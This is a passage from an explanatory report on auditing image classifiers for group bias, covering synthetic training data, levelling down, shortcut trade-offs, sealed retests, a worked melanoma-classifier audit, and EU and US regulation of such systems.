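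When the researchers generated synthetic slices in the same proportions as the real training data, average MCC was about 0.12 lower than with the balanced synthetic set.

The 585 real slices are 1% of the training data, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold gain in efficiency. That figure leaves out the 62,829 real slices they used to train the generator. As in their audit experiment, the test scans appear to overlap with those slices, which could inflate the score of 0.52. The overlap is less likely to explain why training in two stages did better than pooling, because both approaches used the same synthetic images. The study also covers only one dataset and one generator.

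Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tested a similar approach on photographs. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, either as released or after fine-tuning it on the training images. Their best method on average was to sort each group's images into clusters and fine-tune a separate generator on each cluster. They generated 5,000 images per group, kept the 75% that CLIP ranked highest, trained a classifier on these, and then retrained its last layer on the real images.

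The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the original datasets and on extreme versions in which 99.9% of the training images fit the bias. The UTKFace task is to classify gender when nearly all the females are adults and most of the males are children.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace | Waterbirds, extreme | CelebA, extreme | UTKFace, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
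| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion as released | 74.6% | 76.4% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| One generator per cluster | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

Group DRO did best of the methods in the table on all three original datasets, whose smallest groups have 56 training images (Waterbirds), 1,387 (CelebA) and 103 (UTKFace). It failed on the extreme versions, where it had hardly any images of the small groups to weight, while the synthetic images kept worst-group accuracy above 60%. Generators are therefore most useful when there are very few real images of a group.

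Image generators can also fail in that situation. The released Stable Diffusion often drew water behind a waterbird even when the prompt asked for land. On the extreme version of UTKFace, the fine-tuned generators produced many images that were irrelevant or unlike the real data, and the released Stable Diffusion did better. Basu and colleagues also found that pooling real and synthetic images lowered accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the same with small amounts of real data.

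### Making everyone worse off

A correction can close a gap by harming the group that was doing better, which philosophers call levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues applied a range of published fairness methods to CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal error rates. The methods narrowed the gaps between men and women but lowered accuracy for both, including the group that had been doing worse.

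In their explanation, a group's error has three parts: label noise, a systematic part that remains even on training images, and a part that comes from failing to generalise to new images. A large network can memorise its training images and get almost every one right, so all groups look equally good during training and a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. The gap between groups on new images comes almost entirely from the failure to generalise, which penalising unequal errors on training images doesn't reduce. But any method that makes the classifier worse can still shrink the gap, because random guessing gives every group the same error rate.

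*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to how builders select models. If they require equal rates across groups and otherwise maximise accuracy, the best available model may be one that lowers the better-off group's rate. This may not happen if, for example, a model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

Zietlow and colleagues instead generated more varied training faces by blending the latent codes of similar photographs with the same label. With 10,000 real training images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a team that looked only at the gap would have rejected a small improvement. There was a real trade-off when they used 160,000 images and defined four groups by both sex and label. The method then raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%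 but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points.

More recently, Tan and colleagues found that group DRO worsened the classifier's performance for both groups on five of seven datasets, while ordinary augmentation improved it for both groups on all seven. A retest should therefore report each group's error rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between the groups.

### When one shortcut replaces another

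A classifier that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) called this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. They built UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object are linked to the type of car, and found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen the other. Similarly, when Jung and colleagues trained a classifier to ignore the face, it became more sensitive to hair length.

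*MiMu* (2025) offers further evidence from image transformers. When both the background and a watermark predicted the label in the training images, the model relied less on the background than when the background was the only shortcut. If one shortcut reduces reliance on another, removing the watermark could make the model rely more on the background.

Li and colleagues proposed a method that corrects several known shortcuts together, and Delzer and Bender argue that counterfactual edits can in principle do the same. Neither approach corrects a shortcut that nobody has found. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of similar problems in language models, lists how shortcuts influence one another as a question for future research. A team that has corrected a classifier's reliance on snow should repeat the open-ended searches, because the tests for snow will not reveal whether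 the classifier now relies on trees.

### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) tested corrections for medical classifiers on images from other sources, including six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The corrections closed fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on images from other sources. One likely reason is that a new hospital has different scanners, patients and labelling habits, so a threshold or set of weights that balanced errors at the first hospital no longer balances them at the new one.

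Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic groups tended to remain fairer in the new settings. This suggests a way to choose between models before seeing data from the next hospital, but forcing a model to discard such information may not be a good correction. Tan and colleagues cite Charles Jones and colleagues (2025), who found that methods for learning "fair" representations were not useful in tasks where performance matters. The safest course is to test the corrected classifier on labelled images from each new site, because a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another.

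### Retesting on fresh images

The images that revealed a bias can't give a fair test of its correction, because the team may have trained on them, used them to choose settings or studied them to decide what to change. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation images, but on only two when measured on test images. Builders often retrain the last layer on validation images, which may explain part of the drop.

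Choosing the best of many versions makes a classifier look better than it is, even if no version was trained on the audit images. Suppose a team makes 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 10% in group B, and tests each on the same 100 images of that group. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will show about five errors on average, but its error rate on fresh images would still be about 10%. If the team accepts error rates up to 5%, a single version would pass about 6% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would pass about 70% of the time. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of tuning.

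A team can make the retest more reliable by dividing its labelled images before the first audit. It uses one part to diagnose the bias and tune corrections, and keeps the other sealed for the retest. No person should appear in both parts, since a classifier may do well on a new photograph of someone it has already seen. If the corrected classifier fails and the team uses the retest results to improve it, those images become tuning data and the next retest needs new ones.

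The retest should also include the old classifier. The group with the worst results of 40 groups probably had some bad luck as well as a real problem, so its results will often improve on new images even if nobody changes the classifier. Running both versions on the same new images separates this effect from the effect of the correction. Suppose the new version fixes 30 of the old one's errors on group B and makes 10 new ones. If the correction had no effect, the 40 changes should split about evenly between fixes and new errors, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. The actual difference is 20, more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 10 new errors should still be examined, because they may reveal a new shortcut.

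Retraining can change every score, so the team needs to choose the threshold again using its tuning images before it opens the sealed ones. It should then test all the original groups, including those that passed the first time. If the correction used generated images, the sealed set should consist of real photographs. A classifier can learn to recognise traces of the generator, and relying on them would raise its score on more images from the same generator.

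## Making the audit a condition of release

An audit protects people only if a bad result can stop the release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can build such a check into product development. In this framework, auditors first set out the product's purpose and whom it could harm. They then interview the people building it, list the ways it could fail, collect the design documents and run tests. Finally, they compare the results with the original aims and agree on corrections with the engineers, or advise management to abandon the product. Each stage produces documents that let a later reader reconstruct the decisions.

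The framework does not specify how close to equal the error rates must be, so a team has to decide that before it sees any results.

### A melanoma classifier from start to finish

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a public ImageNet network to spot melanoma for a chain of European skin clinics. A nurse photographs a mole and the classifier scores it. Patients whose moles score above the threshold see a dermatologist within two weeks, and the rest within six months. The company follows eight steps.

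| Step | Output | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | A page on who will use the classifier, on whom, and what follows from each result | Any use not on the page needs a new audit |
| 2. List the harmful errors | A list ranked by likelihood and severity | Every severe error gets a test and a pass mark |
| 3. Fix groups, metrics and pass marks | A dated, signed plan | Nobody changes the plan after seeing a result |
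| 4. Test | Error rates and confidence intervals by group | A group that fails goes to step 7 |
| 5. Search for unlisted biases | A log of every suspicion, including dead ends | A suspicion that could break a pass mark goes to step 6 |
| 6. Confirm on real images | Error rates on new photographs | Confirmed failures go to step 7, and unconfirmed ones stay in the record |
| 7. Correct and retest | Results for the old and new versions on sealed images | The team stops after two failed rounds |
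| 8. Decide | A signed decision with reasons | Release if every group passes, restrict if the failing groups can get equally good care without the classifier, and otherwise abandon |

The clinics see about 10,000 adults a year, 12% of whom have Fitzpatrick skin type V or VI. The statement of use excludes children, moles under nails and patients' own phone pictures, because the company has no test images of these.

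A missed melanoma is the worst error, since six months' delay can let the cancer spread. A false alarm leads to an appointment, some worry and occasionally an unnecessary biopsy. To find less obvious failures, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis from engineering, where engineers consider how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Their example is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, which would exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. In the clinics, the same analysis shows that a nurse might trust a low score over her own suspicion, so the company lets nurses refer anyone, whatever the score.

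The company bases the pass mark on the clinics' records, which show that nurses now miss about 15% of melanomas. The plan requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's miss rate to be below 15% in each of three skin-type groups, so a pass is good evidence that the classifier improves on the nurses' average. It also caps false alarms at 25%. Because the limits apply to each group's error rate and not to the gap between groups, the company can't pass by making the classifier worse for everyone else. Naming the metric in advance also stops the team from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

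The company can work out before testing whether it has enough images. It has only 60 images of melanomas on type V or VI skin for each test, so the group passes only if the classifier misses three or fewer. A classifier with a true miss rate of 8% would pass about 28% of the time. Knowing that this group may fail for lack of evidence, the company can start looking for more images or plan for a restricted release.

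In the first test, on photographs from hospital archives, the classifier passes for skin types I to IV and fails for types V and VI. The open-ended search then finds a group of melanomas that the classifier missed in photographs without a ruler. Doctors at the hospitals had often placed a ruler beside moles that already worried them, so the network had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. That cue will be missing from the clinics' photographs because the nurses there don't use rulers.

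To confirm this, partner hospitals photograph suspicious moles with and without a ruler before removing the moles, and keep the pairs of photographs for the 100 that turn out to be melanomas. The classifier misses 6 with the ruler and 19 without it. Its good results for lighter skin had depended partly on the ruler, which would be absent in use.

The company pastes rulers into pictures of harmless moles until rulers are equally common in both classes. It also adds more pictures of melanomas on darker skin and fine-tunes all the model's weights. The retest uses new photographs without rulers, taken with the same type of camera that the clinics use.

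| Skin type | Melanomas in each test | Missed, first test | Missed, retest | 95% interval, retest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 300 | 18 (6.0%) | 20 (6.7%) | 4.4% to 10.1% | Pass |
| III–IV | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 16 (8.0%) | 5.0% to 12.6% | Pass |
| V–VI | 60 | 11 (18.3%) | 5 (8.3%) | 3.6% to 18.1% | Fail |

False alarms are about 20% in every group, which passes. The miss rate for types V and VI is now close to the rate for types III and IV, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate above 15%, so the company restricts the release. Patients with types V and VI skip the classifier and see a dermatologist within two weeks. The classifier would have flagged about a fifth of these 1,200 patients anyway, so the restriction adds roughly 960 fast appointments a year. If a new test on 120 melanomas found the same miss rate, the upper limit would be 14.7% and the company would lift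 the restriction.

If the clinics couldn't offer those appointments, the choice would be harder, because the classifier is probably better than the nurses for this group too. But relaxing the rule after seeing the result would make every later pass mark negotiable. The company should delay the release and run the larger test.

### What an auditor can do with more access

The company's own staff can examine everything. An outsider may see only the label that comes back for each picture.

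| Access | What it allows | In the melanoma case |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Error rates by group, and edits that flip a decision | The auditor finds the extra misses, but only by thinking to test rulers |
| Scores | Tests at other thresholds, and changes too small to flip a decision | Removing a ruler lowers a score from 0.70 to 0.55, still above a threshold of 0.5 |
| Weights | Searches of the hidden layers, experiments that suppress a suspect concept, and proof of which version the auditor tested | Suppressing the network's response to rulers makes the two photographs of a mole score alike |
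| Training data and records | Counts of each attribute by label, and checks for wrong labels or test images that were also in training | Rulers appear beside 40% of melanomas and 5% of harmless moles |

An auditor can show that a classifier is biased using only its output labels, as *Gender Shades* did with commercial products. More access mainly helps auditors find causes and biases that no one has listed. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. But according to Raji and colleagues, outsiders often get only outputs, because companies protect training data and unfinished models as trade secrets.

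### Internal and independent auditors

The main argument for internal auditors is their access. Employees can read the training records, question the engineers and begin before the product is public, whereas outside audits usually come after it has affected people. Raji and colleagues argue by analogy with aviation and medical devices, where internal checks have helped to control risk for decades. They illustrate their framework with two imagined products and do not measure whether it improves a real one.

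"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Two of the paper's nine authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team, and both had left the company by February 2021. Google fired Mitchell and said that Gebru had resigned, which Gebru disputed. Her departure followed a dispute over a research paper, not a product audit, but an auditor whose career depends on the manager who wants the launch is in a similarly weak position and should report to someone else.

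Requiring independent audits does not guarantee that they happen. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it. Auditors who depend on a company for repeat business also have a reason to go easy on it.

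Dividing the work avoids some of these problems. The company's own auditors can run the first six steps, where access matters most, while an outside auditor holds the sealed images and runs the retest. The company then can't tune the classifier to those images or quietly drop a bad result.

### What model cards report

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 partly so that developers would publish results by group. The melanoma classifier's card should include the retest table, the excluded uses and the restriction on skin types V and VI.

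Few published model cards contain this much. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that the evaluation and limitations sections were each completed in fewer than one in five. They did not count how many cards report results by group, but presumably even fewer do. Guimard and colleagues point out that even a complete card may leave out the bias that matters to a particular user.

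Public documents for medical AI have similar gaps. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Manufacturers may have given the agency more detail, but a hospital choosing between products would not see it.

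Documentation needs checking too. Raji and colleagues' own example lists 85.8% of the people in CelebA as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned. The figures appear to be swapped, since most celebrities in CelebA have light skin.

### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its duties for "high-risk" systems closely match the steps above. Article 9 requires developers to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Article 10 requires suitably representative data and measures to detect, prevent and reduce harmful bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups, so the company would still have to choose its 15% limit and defend it.

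These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes some biometric systems but not ordinary content filtering, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The melanoma classifier belongs to the later group because the EU's medical device law requires an outside assessment of such diagnostic software. That law already applies and requires clinical evidence before sale. The duties for medical devices may still change, because the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws give enough protection to replace parts of the AI Act.

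Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch a classifier in July 2028 and keep selling the same design to private clinics. The exemption could also discourage corrections, since retraining a classifier to remove a bias might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once.

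### US guidance and international standards

In the United States, companies need the FDA's permission to sell most diagnostic software, and binding federal rules require them to document how they design and test it. The agency's advice on AI is not binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what an application should contain, including performance in relevant groups of patients, and how to manage risks over a product's life. The document is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

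A second document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but also non-binding. Such a plan describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The melanoma company could use one to add training images of darker skin, and each update would have to meet the original pass marks.

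The rules for hospitals that build their own classifiers may change. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a proposal by former FDA head Scott Gottlieb. He wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

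International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 describes ways to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression models. ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, the biometric standard described earlier, would apply to face recognition but not to the melanoma classifier. Following either one does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, because the Act grants a legal presumption of compliance only for standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal.

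### Cost, privacy and suppliers

The two rounds of tests in the melanoma case need 1,120 photographs of confirmed melanomas, as well as the 100 pairs. A small company could hardly collect these alone, so it would help if hospitals or regulators maintained shared test sets that developers can't download. Less dangerous classifiers need less work, and Raji and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their process for them. A team building an app that names garden flowers might finish the first four steps in a day.

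Privacy law limits the collection of group labels. A patient's skin type is health data, which EU law protects strictly. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a to the AI Act, which already applies and allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias. Several of its conditions affect how a team can run an audit:

- Synthetic or anonymised data must be unable to do the job. The melanoma company could cite Watanabe and colleagues' study, in which synthetic images pointed to the wrong skin type as the worst for all three classifiers.
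- Other parties may not have access to the data. An outside auditor may therefore have to bring its own images, or write tests for the company's staff to run.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It may then have no labelled images left for checking the next version.

A supplier can change an online classifier at any time, whereas downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them. The customer can detect changes by storing the classifier's scores for a few hundred fixed images, then rerunning those images every week and comparing the results. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice of any change and enough time to repeat the audit before the new version goes live.

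When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, suppliers of components will have to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that a developer needs to comply. The amended Act exempts tools and components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. The melanoma company would therefore probably have no right to help from whoever published its starting weights.

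### Monitoring after release

Even a careful test may not match conditions in the clinics, so before release the company can run the classifier there for a few months, recording its scores without letting them affect anyone's care. After release, different kinds of monitoring catch different problems.

| What the audit missed | What would catch it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera or different lighting | The share of patients flagged, by clinic and camera | Days to weeks |
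| A silent change by the supplier | Repeated scoring of a fixed set of pictures | At the next run |
| A change in who comes to the clinics | Monthly counts of patients by group | Months |
| More missed melanomas | Comparison of scores with later diagnoses | Six months or more |
| A bias that nobody listed | Staff overrides, complaints and repeated searches of new mistakes | Unpredictable |
| A high error rate in a rare group | Results pooled from many clinics | Years |

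The plan should specify in advance what result will trigger action. If one in 50 of the 8,800 patients with skin types I to IV has melanoma, the clinics will see about 176 cases a year. At a miss rate of 8%, the classifier would miss about 14 of them. More than 21 misses in a year would be about two standard deviations above that, and could prompt the company to suspend the classifier and repeat the audit.

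The company can count these misses only because every patient sees a dermatologist within six months. If low-scoring patients went home without that visit, most misses would stay hidden. Links to a cancer registry would then work better than calling back a random 5% of these patients, which would add about 345 examinations a year and find, on average, fewer than one missed melanoma.

Monitoring is weakest for the smallest groups. If one in 400 patients with skin type V or VI has melanoma, the clinics will see three cases a year and need 20 years to collect 60. So the company can't release the classifier for this group and then rely on monitoring to show whether it is safe.

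### When not to deploy

Besides the photo booth, Raji and colleagues imagine a product that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. A false positive can break up a family, and a false negative can leave a child in danger. They conclude that a company might have to delay or cancel such a project, even if its engineers have a plan for reducing the risks. The photo booth is different because its owner can leave the automatic trigger off by default and let customers press a button.

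The melanoma company could restrict its release because the excluded patients had a good alternative. If they had no such alternative, a restriction might leave the people whom the classifier serves worst with longer waits or no service, so the company should withhold the product until it passes for everyone. It should also stop if two rounds of correction have failed, or if the clinics can't tell it how patients fared afterwards.

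Some classifiers should fail the audit at the first step. A model meant to detect honesty from a photograph of a face can't be tested against correct answers, because its labels are only the opinions of the people who labelled the pictures. It could have equal error rates in every group and still be wrong to use on anyone.
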